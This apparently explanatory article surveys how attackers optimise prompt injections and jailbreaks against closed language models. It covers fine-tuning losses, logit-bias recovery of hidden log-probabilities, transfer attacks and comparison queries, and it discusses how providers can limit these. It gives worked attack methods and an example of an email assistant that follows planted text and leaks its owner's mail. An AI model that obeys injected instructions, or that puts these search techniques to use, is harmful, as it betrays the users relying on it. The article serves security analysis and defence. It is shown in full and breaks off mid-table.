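# Loss-guided and gradient-free attacks on closed language models: what access they need and how providers can limit it

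## Closed models, losses and levels of access

A closed-weight model is a language model whose developer keeps its parameters secret. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers set during training. Outsiders can use such a model only through a hosted service. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models mostly work this way. A customer sends a prompt through the inference interface and gets text back, sometimes with probabilities. Some providers also offer a fine-tuning interface, where the customer uploads examples of good answers and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The original, which everyone else continues to use, is the base model.

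Without a model's weights, an attacker can't use the most direct ways of computing an input that makes the model misbehave, but can still search by trial and error. The attacker changes a prompt slightly and keeps the change if it helped. This requires only a way to measure improvement, and both kinds of interface may return numbers that can be used for this. If the measure is a loss, the search is a loss-guided attack. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) ran one against Gemini in *Fun-tuning*, using the training losses that Google's fine-tuning interface reported.

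### Token probabilities and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The service picks one by some sampling rule and appends it, and the process repeats until a special end token is picked. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so in practice one uses the log-probability of a string, which is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and is never above zero.

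Training uses the same quantity with the sign turned round. For a prompt *x* and a target string *y* of *m* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Finding the prompt that makes a chosen answer most probable and finding the prompt with the lowest loss are the same problem. (Anyone checking this against Labunets and colleagues will find a minus sign inside their definition of "Logprobs" and a second one in the objective they minimise. Taken literally the two cancel; the aim they state in words, to minimise the cross-entropy, is the one above.)

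Suppose the target has two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.2 given the first. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. If changing a word in the prompt raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss drops to 0.51 + 1.20 = 1.71.

Two prompts can produce the same visible answer even when the second makes the target token more likely. If the service always picks the likeliest token, and the same wrong token leads with a probability of 0.4 both times, both prompts return that token. An attacker who sees only the text has no reason to prefer the second prompt, but one who also sees the loss can tell that it is the better one to build on.

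A service that samples at random reveals a little more. The target then appears in 10% of answers to the first prompt and 18% of answers to the second. Detecting that difference by counting takes about 300 answers per prompt, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), whereas a single pair of accurate losses is enough. Counting is impractical for longer targets. If a target has ten tokens, each with probability 0.2, the whole string appears about once in ten million answers. Raising each probability to 0.3 makes it appear about once in 170,000. A tester who reads a few hundred answers is very unlikely to see it in either case, so a yes-or-no result gives almost no information until the search is nearly finished. The loss shows progress from the first step, and in this example it falls from 16.1 to 12.0.

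Some services report the loss per token instead of the sum, which turns 2.30 into 1.15, and the two figures cannot be compared across targets of different lengths. The loss also applies to only one exact string. A model may produce what the attacker wants in other words, or produce the string and then add a warning to the user, so a low loss suggests that an attack will succeed but does not prove it.

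### What a fine-tuning job takes in and reports back

The customer starts with examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts a file with as few as ten examples, and its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide suggests starting with 50 well-made ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises at least 100 to 500.

Then come the settings. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference has three for ordinary supervised training, and Microsoft Azure's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes the same three in the same words:

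- The batch size is the number of examples the job processes together in one step. A thousand examples in batches of ten make a hundred steps.
- The learning rate fixes how far each step changes the parameters. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud let the customer set only a multiplier on a rate that the provider has chosen. The Gemini interface that Labunets and colleagues studied took a learning rate directly.
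- The number of epochs is the number of complete passes through the examples.

A July 2026 copy of Google Cloud's guide lists no batch size setting for customers, but it does list adapter size, which determines how many parameters the job trains.

At each step, the model computes its loss on the current batch, and the job then updates the parameters to lower it. This order matters for security because the first loss in a job is computed before any update, so it is the base model's loss. How quickly later losses move away from the base model's depends on the learning rate. Batch size also matters because each reported loss covers a whole batch. A batch of ten produces one combined loss for all ten examples, so an example's own loss is reported only when the batch contains nothing else.

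Providers differ in the measurements they return from a fine-tuning job. The Gemini interface in *Fun-tuning* returned the training loss for every step. Google Cloud lists three measurements for Gemini 2.0 Flash: the loss at each training step, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, and the number of tokens it predicted. If a customer also uploads a validation set, which is not used for training, Google Cloud returns the same three measurements for that set. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. The sample checkpoint in its guide includes a validation loss of 0.134 and a token accuracy of 0.874.

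Developers have legitimate reasons to want these figures. Without them, several kinds of training failure look alike until the customer has paid for the job and tried the model. A flat loss suggests that the learning rate is too low or that something is wrong with the examples, while an erratic loss suggests that the rate is too high. The most common problem is overfitting, in which the model memorises its examples and gets worse at everything else. When this happens, the training loss keeps falling but the validation loss, measured on held-back examples, starts to rise. OpenAI offers checkpoints so that the developer can return to a version from before that rise. OpenAI and Google also recommend lowering the learning rate to reduce overfitting, so a customer who lowers it appears to be following their guidance.

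Labunets and colleagues conclude that utility and security are "fundamentally at odds" here. The two do seem to conflict, but less than that phrase suggests, because a developer mostly looks at the trend in the loss over many steps, while an attacker needs to compare individual loss values.

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Google Cloud's guide still includes instructions for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash.

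### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attackers, and auditors as well, by how much of a system they can see. For a search over prompts the useful division is this:

| Access | What the outsider gets | What a search can go by |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients | The exact loss, and the direction in which it falls |
| Grey-box | Some numerical scores, such as log-probabilities or a training loss | The loss, or an estimate of it |
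| Black-box | Output text alone | Whether the text looks like success |

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) carried them over to AI systems. It describes grey-box access as a range with "many corresponding shades of grey". It calls the lightest shade "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

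Fine-tuning interfaces don't fit the scheme well, and authors disagree about how to classify them. The 2024 audit paper lists the ability to fine-tune under white-box access, as does *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) in its definitions of access levels. Labunets and colleagues call the same interface grey-box because it returns a loss. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it black-box, assuming that the attacker uploads data and observes only output. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a study of attacks that extract training data, classifies access as black-box even when the attacker can compute the model's loss on a text of their choice.

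A fine-tuning interface lets the customer change a copy of the model and also reports numbers about the model. Most of the threats in Li and colleagues' survey come from the change. For example, a customer might train away the copy's refusals or plant a hidden trigger in it. A loss-guided attack needs only the numbers. The attacker may discard the tuned copy, because the prompt he is looking for is meant to work on the base model that other people use. To assess this risk, a provider needs to know which numbers the interface returns, how precise they are and whether each belongs to a single input, details that the label "black-box" leaves out.

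Withholding log-probabilities hinders auditors as well as developers. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities let an evaluator measure a model's capabilities with less random variation than sampled answers do. They also describe a risk unrelated to adversarial prompts, which is that an outsider can analyse log-probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, such as its hidden dimension. They propose giving evaluators deeper access under controls such as temporary accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements, few of which apply to a public interface that anyone can sign up for.

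### Searching with and without gradients

Prompts are hard to optimise because they consist of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues addressed this problem with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which became the standard white-box attack. It uses the gradient, the set of derivatives that describe how the loss would respond to a small change in each number the model works on. The model represents every token as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives a rough forecast of whether swapping the token at any position in the prompt for any other token would lower the loss. The method uses these forecasts to shortlist swaps, computes the actual loss for the shortlisted candidates, and keeps the best one.

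With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible single-token changes, and the gradient gives a first ranking of all of them from one calculation. The ranking is rough because derivatives describe the effect of tiny steps, while replacing a token is a large jump, so the method has to check its shortlist against the real loss.

In gradient-free search, an attacker changes the input at random or by a rule of thumb, gets a score for each change, and continues from the best one. Without gradients to predict which changes will help, the attacker tries many useless ones and needs more evaluations to make the same progress, but doesn't need the weights. An outsider who can get a loss for inputs of his choice can therefore still run the search. This weakens the argument that secret weights protect a model from optimisation. Secrecy hides the gradients, but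 whether it also hides the loss depends on what the provider's interfaces report.

Attackers without access to a loss can still compute an attack on a model with public weights and try it on the closed model, where it may also work. They can also rephrase a request until one version works. If the inference interface returns log-probabilities, they can use those to score their attempts.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

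A search of this kind needs a target string. Two problems that people often confuse differ in who chooses the target and whom the attack is against. One is the jailbreak, in which the user is the adversary and gets the model to produce something its provider forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model's answer goes to that same user.

In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The model then follows those instructions instead of the user's. Labunets and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends an unsolicited message to someone with an email assistant. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant follows the instructions in the message and also sends the user's correspondence to the attacker. Such attacks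 are possible because the model receives the user's request and the third party's text as one sequence of tokens, although the two deserve very different degrees of trust.

Usage varies here too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers "direct and indirect prompt injection" and lists misuse violations separately, according to the OECD's summary. The email case is an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction, which makes it similar to a jailbreak.

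Jailbreaks and prompt injections use the same mathematical method, in which the attacker chooses a target string and searches for an input that lowers its loss. The defences differ because a provider can train a model to refuse forbidden content and screen for it, while the output of an injection may look harmless. A wrong answer about what a program prints or a misleading summary of a document breaks no content policy, and only someone who knows what the user asked for could recognise the error.

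## The attacker's account, target and limits

Labunets and colleagues studied prompt injection because they consider it the most realistic security problem for systems built on large models. Their attacker is an outsider with an ordinary developer account who can submit fine-tuning jobs and read the returned losses, but has no access to the weights or to anyone else's conversations.

The victim uses an assistant built on the same base model. The attacker first chooses what the assistant should answer, for instance a false statement about what a program prints. He writes an instruction to that effect in plain English, surrounds it with adjustable tokens, and uses his own fine-tuning jobs to search for tokens that lower the loss on the chosen answer. Then he plants the finished text in an email, a web page or a code file. Days or weeks later, the victim asks an ordinary question about that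 material, and the assistant reads the planted text along with the rest. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account, and the provider sees only a developer who keeps tuning models and never uses them.

### Limits on length and on what the answer may reveal

A calendar entry has little room for an attack, so Labunets and colleagues capped the length of the planted text. All their attack texts are shorter than 500 characters, and 97% are under 100 tokens. The search controls 40 tokens, half before the instruction and half after, and the instruction takes up the rest. In the code examples they also ruled out line breaks, because the planted text has to stay inside one valid comment or the program breaks.

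The cap makes the search harder because there are fewer tokens to change, but the text is still conspicuous. Substituting random tokens produces strings that look like gibberish, and a programmer who opened the file would probably notice the comment. The attack relies on nobody looking closely at what the assistant reads, which is a fair assumption for a long web page but less so for a file under code review.

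The answer has to be stealthy, so the model must produce only what the attacker wants. Gemini sometimes revealed the injection. In one test, a program calculated the area of a circle, and the planted comment told the model to report the output as 10. Gemini described what the code does and added that a comment "explicitly overrides the function's calculation". The researchers counted such answers as failures because they alert the user that something is wrong.

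This affected how they scored everything else. They took their cases from Meta's PurpleLlama benchmark, in which a second language model judges each response by answering a question about it. For the circle program, the question was only whether the response contained "10", which is also true of a response that exposes the injection. The researchers rewrote the questions so that a response fails if it mentions a trick, an override or an ambiguity. In another case, about population figures, the original question wrongly rejected "The sum of all populations is one hundred", the answer the attacker wanted, and wrongly accepted a response that called the question "a bit of a trick".

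The stricter standard seems right for false answers, but it is too strict for injections that make an assistant do something. If an assistant forwards a mailbox to a stranger and then mentions it, the owner learns about the leak too late to stop it.

### Where the plan can fail

Write *t* for the text that the assistant's developer and user supply, *a* for the attacker's text and *y* for the answer he wants. He looks for

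$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} L_{M}(y \mid \hat{t}, a)$$

where *M* is the model he can tune and $\hat{t}$ is his guess at *t*. The victim's assistant runs some model *M′* on the real *t*, so the attack works only if $L_{M'}(y \mid t, a^{*})$ is low as well. In the main experiments the researchers knew *t* exactly, and they tested the attacks on the model they had computed them for. A real attacker can count on neither.

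If the deployed model differs from the tunable one, the search still lowers the loss, but on the wrong model. The resulting text may still work on the deployed model, though less reliably. Attacks computed on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on that model and about half the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attacker may not know which model a product uses, or whether its developer has tuned it. New models also tend to reach users before customers can tune them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 2 September 2026, and tuning for it became generally available eleven weeks later, on 20 November. Earlier that year, a customer with tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in production, worried by the wait, asked on Google's developer forum how he was supposed to plan his migration (*When will supervised fine-tuning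 be available for Gemini 3.x models*).

The surrounding text is harder to get right. In the experiments, the search had the exact system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the user's exact question. The researchers also computed a new attack for each of the 40 cases, and an attack text made for one case doesn't necessarily work in another. A real attacker can't know whether the owner of a mailbox will ask for a summary of the latest email or ask whether it needs a reply. If he guesses badly, the optimised tokens may lose much of their effect, leaving him with little more than the plain-English instruction between them.

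He can hedge by collecting *n* plausible versions of the surrounding text and minimising the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{M}(y \mid \hat{t}_i, a)$$

Each candidate then needs *n* loss evaluations instead of one, so twenty guesses require twenty times as many. The result is also a compromise, since no text can have a lower loss for a given question than the best text for that question alone. Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 suggest that this compromise can greatly reduce success. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google used 15 million queries and internal access to search for universal texts that would make the model disclose sensitive information, and success rates stayed between 0 and 9%. I would not put much weight on the exact gap, because the goals and search methods differed too.

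The attacker can guess the user's question most easily when software writes it. A button that summarises the current page sends the same words every time, and an attacker with access to the product can try to find out what they are. The conversation's layout also matters. Gemini's fine-tuning interface did not accept multi-turn conversations in the format the deployed model receives, so the researchers had to rebuild that format inside their training examples.

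Even if the model follows the planted instructions, an action such as sending mail still requires a tool call, which software outside the model can refuse. Google Cloud offers a policy engine that checks an agent's tool calls and, by default, compares them with what the user asked for. According to its documentation, switching off this comparison reduces protection against indirect prompt injection. For models that operate a computer, developers can require a person to confirm financial transactions or changes to data. A filter may also catch the planted text before it reaches the model, and a mail program that shortens or reformats messages may accidentally corrupt the optimised tokens.

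Labunets and colleagues tested none of these controls. They scored the text of answers, in cases such as misleading summaries and links to phishing sites. They did not test the assistant that forwards its owner's mail, which is an illustration in their introduction. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often an agent with guarded tools would do damage. Guards on tools don't prevent false summaries, though, because the model writes them without calling a tool.

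The remaining obstacles are time and money. One attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which added up to about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro (about 10 minutes per job) and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash (about 40 minutes per job). Google charged nothing for these jobs in November 2024, and the researchers spent less than $10 on the queries that checked their results. They hit no rate limit. Jobs slowed down when a single account ran many at once, but they point out that an attacker could use several trial accounts.

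Tuning can cost much more than that. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per job on closed models. Its main jobs processed about fifteen times as many examples, counting repeats. If price is proportional to the number of examples, 90 of the smaller jobs would cost around $300. This figure is rough because the examples differ in length, but a cost near that would deter an attacker who plants text at random more than one who targets a particular company.

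Waiting time is harder to get around, because most jobs in a search start from the result of the one before. If each job sat in a queue for a day, a 90-job attack would take three months, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. Google Cloud excludes supervised tuning from its service-level guarantees, so customers have no firm promise. A long series of jobs also leaves a pattern the provider could detect. Labunets and colleagues describe their jobs as indistinguishable from benign ones, which may be true of any single job, but few honest customers run 90 in a row and never use the tuned models.

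### Reading the loss and changing the model

The better-known danger of fine-tuning interfaces is harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a copy of the model to stop refusing requests and then uses that copy. Murphy and colleagues showed that this could remove safeguards from closed models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Harmful fine-tuning aims to change the model, but such changes hinder a loss-guided attack.

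Li and colleagues define a fine-tuning attack as one that pushes the model's behaviour outside its expected safety boundaries after a parameter update, and they exclude attacks that work through prompts alone. Their definition leaves out loss-guided attacks, even though these need a fine-tuning interface, so a provider that based its list of risks on the definition would miss them.

The provider can delete a harmfully tuned copy of its model from its servers or block the account that made it. But a loss-guided attack produces a short piece of text, and closing the attacker's account does not remove that text from the web pages and mailboxes where he has planted it.

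A provider can look for harmful fine-tuning by screening the training examples and testing the tuned copy before anyone uses it. A copy tuned in a loss-guided attack would pass this test because it behaves like the base model. Screening the examples helps against this attack only where a classifier recognises well-known injection phrases, since the target answers can look harmless. Hiding the training loss removes the score that guides this attack, but it does not stop a customer from training a model not to refuse.

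### Who can still fine-tune closed models

Labunets and colleagues could assume that almost anyone was able to sign up and start a fine-tuning job. By late 2026, who can do so depends heavily on the provider.

| Service | Closed models open to tuning | Who can start a job | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | None since May 2025 | Nobody | November 2025 |
| Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers | November 2026 |
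| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, as of 2025 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock customers | 2025 |

Labunets and colleagues attacked the Gemini API. Google restricted the API's tuning parameters in April 2025, and a month later retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that customers could tune there. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) directs customers to Vertex AI and mentions plans to bring tuning back. Unless Google has since restored tuning, nobody can repeat the published attack in its original form.

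Access to tuning has widened on Google's cloud platform. In mid-2026 customers still had to ask for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, as one did in the forum post *Allowlist request*. Google Cloud made tuning generally available for that model and the two 3.5 models on 19 October. Its announcements of the four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, don't mention tuning, so an attacker targeting one of them would probably have to compute the attack text on a Flash model and hope that it also works on the target. The Flash models are also worthwhile targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is the default in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code. CodeMender has its own prompt injection filter and runs commands in a sandbox.

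Google Cloud also began previewing reinforcement learning fine-tuning in its console on 15 September. Customers supply a function that scores the model's answers and can follow training and evaluation metrics in real time. A provider would have to check whether those metrics would help an attacker, separately from whether the supervised training loss does.

OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune models, so an attacker there would have to be a customer who already does, or break into such a customer's account. OpenAI keeps existing fine-tuned models running until it retires their base model. It has scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for 23 October 2026.

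OpenAI's dates apply only to its own platform, so what Microsoft offers through Azure may differ. The Bedrock entry comes from Murphy and colleagues' experiments, which are too old to show what Amazon offers now. Once OpenAI accepts no more tuning jobs on its platform, outsiders there will have to use the inference interface to get a score from one of its models.

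## Attacks that need only the inference interface

An attacker can get nearly the same number as a training loss from an inference interface that returns log-probabilities, without uploading examples or waiting for a training job. In early 2024, three research groups used log-probabilities to attack OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since made such attacks harder, but other attacks don't need any numbers from the interface. To judge how much its training loss helps attackers, a provider has to compare it with what they can already do through the inference interface.

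### Searching with log-probabilities

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box method, needs the weights only to shortlist token swaps. They made the shortlist with a small open model, Mistral 7B, and scored the shortlisted swaps with log-probabilities from OpenAI's service.

The researchers tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce exact harmful strings. They succeeded for 79.6% of 574 strings when spending at most 10 cents on queries per string, and for 86.0% when spending up to 20 cents. Strings longer than the adversarial prompt were much harder, but a longer prompt and a bigger budget produced those too, at an average of 41 cents each.

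Part of this success came from the starting prompt, which already invited the target string and by itself produced 161 of the 574 strings. The search solved about 330 of the other 413 (roughly 80%) within the 20-cent budget. When it started from random tokens instead, only two of the first 20 strings worked. Log-probabilities helped a great deal, but at this budget they mainly helped an attacker who already had a good starting prompt.

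A test on open models better isolates how much the score helps. Hayase and colleagues computed attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna and tried them on the 7-billion version. None produced the exact string. When the search also used the smaller model's loss, 38.8% did, though the query budget was far larger than for GPT-3.5.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design for jailbreaks. The open model Vicuna-7B supplied gradients for the shortlist, and OpenAI's interface supplied the scores. Two of the researchers read every response and counted an attack as successful only if the response could help someone cause harm. With at most 25,000 queries per request, the attack succeeded on 84% of 50 requests against an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% against a newer one. A successful jailbreak of the newer version cost $0.88 on average.

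Only 6 of the 37 successful jailbreaks of the newer version contained the target sentence word for word. In the others, the model complied in different words, so the log-probability of a fixed sentence is only a rough guide for a jailbreak. It suits prompt injection better when the attacker wants one particular false answer.

Both groups also measured how much less effective a search is without gradients or a helper model. On Llama-2-7B, an open model that had resisted earlier attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues' improved white-box attack succeeded in 94% of cases with gradients and 78% with randomly chosen swaps, compared with 56% for the original gradient attack. Hayase and colleagues likewise found that their random version did about 30% better than the original attack.

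Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion simplified the method further in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). They wrote a persuasive prompt by hand, appended a string of tokens, and changed those tokens at random. They kept a change if it raised the log-probability of a single word that might begin a compliant answer. They report 100% success on 50 harmful requests for every model in their main comparison, including GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge.

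That figure again reflects both the search and the handwritten prompt, which alone jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 50 requests. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) later reran the attack in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* and also recorded its success rate before any search. The search raised the success rate from 54% to 100% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 28% to 56% on GPT-4.1 mini. These increases are a better measure of what log-probabilities add than the 100% success rate alone.

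Scores from a safety filter can guide a search in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service rates a text between 0 and 1 for several kinds of harm. Hayase and colleagues used the sum of these ratings as their loss and found a 20-token ending that raised the share of harmful strings the service missed from about a third to 99.2%. They measured this on 554 strings that they had not used in the search. The search took 2,000 requests, which OpenAI did not charge for.

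### How token biases revealed hidden probabilities

OpenAI's chat interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. A word that the model tends to avoid is rarely among them, so the list alone would often give an attacker no score. The attacker could get one by combining the list with a second feature.

A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The second feature, logit bias, let customers add a constant to the logit of a chosen token, for instance to keep a word out of the output or make it more common. An attacker could add a large enough bias to push any token into the top five, and the service would then report that token's altered probability. Because he knew the size of the bias, he could calculate the original probability.

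Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A bias that multiplies its odds by 10,000 raises the probability to about 50%, which puts the token at or near the top of the list. Dividing the new odds by 10,000 recovers the original odds, and so the hidden probability. Listing only five tokens hid the other probabilities only while customers couldn't change a token's rank. A provider that checks each feature separately would miss this weakness.

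The method used many queries because the attacker had to score each target token separately. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that, with a target of about 18 tokens and 32 candidates per round, two queries per token would use up 25,000 queries in 21 rounds. They saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's output departed from the target. Hayase and colleagues stopped scoring a candidate once its partial loss exceeded the loss of every prompt they were keeping, which cut their costs by about 30%.

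Noise in OpenAI's results did not protect the model either. Hayase and colleagues scored one prompt 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the loss. The best and worst prompts their search was keeping usually differed in loss by at least 3. The noise would have to be many times larger to disrupt a search among candidates that far apart, although it matters more when progress is slow and the candidates are close together.

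### What OpenAI restricted and what remains

According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI restricted its interface in two steps. Around September 2023 it stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the customer's prompt. Until then, an attacker could include the target in the prompt and read its log-probability directly. In March 2024 OpenAI changed logit bias so that it no longer affected the list of most likely tokens.

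Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that the second change made the two earlier attacks ineffective. This is true of the attacks as published, but Hayase and colleagues noted in May 2024 that an outsider could still infer the hidden values at a much higher cost, because a bias still affected which token the model produced. The smallest bias that makes the model produce a given token shows how far that token's score was below the highest score, and an attacker can narrow this down by repeated trials. In 2025, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues still described OpenAI's interface as open to this method in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*.

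Each trial halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten trials narrow it about a thousandfold. If an attacker needs ten queries per token instead of two, the 25,000 queries in Sitawarin and colleagues' example last for four rounds instead of 21. The extra queries are an obstacle when the target is a long string, but they do little to protect a single word. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed the log-probability of only one common word, and their attack still worked on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the change.

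*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) lists more thorough remedies for a related problem, in which outsiders use the same two features to learn about the model's final layer. It calls removing logit bias perhaps the simplest defence, but notes that researchers use the feature to constrain a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning. As a compromise, providers could replace logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. Customers could then still ban words but could no longer raise a token's score by a known amount.

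Besides showing how well an attack is going, log-probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the log-probabilities of the answer. It exactly recovered 51% of the prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, against 23% for the best earlier method of this kind, and about 33% of those given to Llama 3 Instruct. With a recovered system prompt, an attacker who plants text in someone else's assistant would have to guess less about what surrounds that text.

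By 2025, whether customers could get log-probabilities depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues could get them for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, but not for GPT-5 mini or any of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic had not offered them in early 2024 either, according to Sitawarin and colleagues. GPT-4o apparently still returned them in 2026, because *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used its list of most likely tokens. The attack learns from an aligned model's behaviour which continuations count as safe, then steers the choice of each token away from them, rather than searching for a prompt.

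These studies suggest that OpenAI's older models return log-probabilities and that newer closed models tend not to. The evidence for newer models is limited because the studies include only one GPT-5 model and no flagship from late 2026. An auditor should check each model's current interface instead of relying on the provider's usual practice.

### Transfer and attacks guided by a second model

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't protect a model from attacks computed on another model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the open model Vicuna to compute adversarial text that worked on GPT-4 in 46% of cases and on Google's Bard in 66%. Hayase and colleagues cite these figures, along with 2% for Claude.

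Sitawarin and colleagues give two reasons why transfer works. Many language models have similar architectures and train on overlapping web text. Developers also train open models on the answers of closed ones, so the open models pick up some of the closed models' behaviour. Transfer should therefore work well between some pairs of models and badly between others, as the figures for GPT-4 and Claude show.

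An attacker can choose a better stand-in than Vicuna. Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke Claude 3 Sonnet on all 50 requests with adversarial text they had computed on GPT-4 Turbo. The search needed log-probabilities, which OpenAI returned and Anthropic did not. On other Claude models, they needed no search because they used a feature that let customers write the first words of the answer. They also reached a 100% success rate on these models, although they warn that the judge wrongly counted several Claude 2.1 answers as successful jailbreaks.

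Transfer does much worse when the attacker needs an exact answer. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, pure transfer produced none of the exact strings, even between two sizes of Vicuna. A search guided by the target's own loss has its clearest advantage in such cases. This advantage also matters for the Gemini attack, in which Labunets and colleagues wanted a specific false answer with no warning attached.

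Attackers can also use a second language model for guidance. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites a harmful request repeatedly, using the target's replies to revise each attempt. TAP develops several series of rewrites in parallel and uses another model to judge the results so that it can drop the weak ones. Neither needs log-probabilities, and both produce ordinary sentences, which are harder to filter than strings of random tokens.

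Sitawarin and colleagues compared TAP with their own log-probability attack. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 80% of requests and the log-probability attack on 84%, but this difference means little because the scoring differed slightly. The gap was wider on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo (58% against 74%) and on Llama-2-7B (4% against 48%). TAP needed only about 92 queries on average, but running its attacking and judging models added to the expense, so each success on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about twice as much as with the log-probability attack.

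They suspect that rewriting is limited to text the attacking model tends to generate. A token search can try strings that no language model would generate. This would explain the large gap on Llama-2-7B, where ordinary rephrasing almost never worked.

The second model can be a small network instead of a language model that writes prompts. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to alter a few words of a request. Its reward came from Llama-Guard-4-12B, an open safety classifier that outputs a confidence score for whether a text is unsafe. They then used the trained network on other models, whose developers had supplied no scores for the training.

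Training helped in all six test settings. The network used fewer queries than PAIR in all six, and the judge considered fewer of the target model's responses safe in four. Llama Guard was sometimes both the judge and the source of the reward, so the tests judged by OpenAI's moderation service are more convincing. An attacker can download a classifier like Llama Guard and query it without limit, and the target model's provider never sees those queries.

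### Asking the target to compare

Any of these substitutes, whether a stand-in or a judge, may react differently from the target, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a signal from the target itself, using only its text. The obvious way was to ask the model for a rating, such as its confidence, from 1 to 100, that a picture contained a dog. When they altered a picture step by step and asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B for a rating each time, nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95.

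A search can't use ratings like these because a small change to an input usually alters the model's confidence too little to change the rating. The attacker then doesn't know which version to keep. Models also often refused to rate jailbreak prompts.

Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the model both versions and asked which was closer to the goal. The model only had to judge which input had the stronger effect, rather than rate its confidence on a scale, and models often treated the question as harmless. The search then kept the preferred version, changed it at random and repeated the comparison.

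They checked this on the same Qwen model, whose true scores they could read. It sometimes ranked the worse image higher, but only when the two had nearly equal scores, so these mistakes did little damage. More often it missed an improvement, which wastes a query but does not send the search in the wrong direction.

The main image test used 57 photographs that every model had recognised correctly. The researchers allowed 1,000 queries and limited how much each pixel could change. An attack succeeded if the model denied that the picture contained its subject. For the transfer attack, they used three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, to compute the altered images.

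| Model | Comparison alone | Log-probabilities alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
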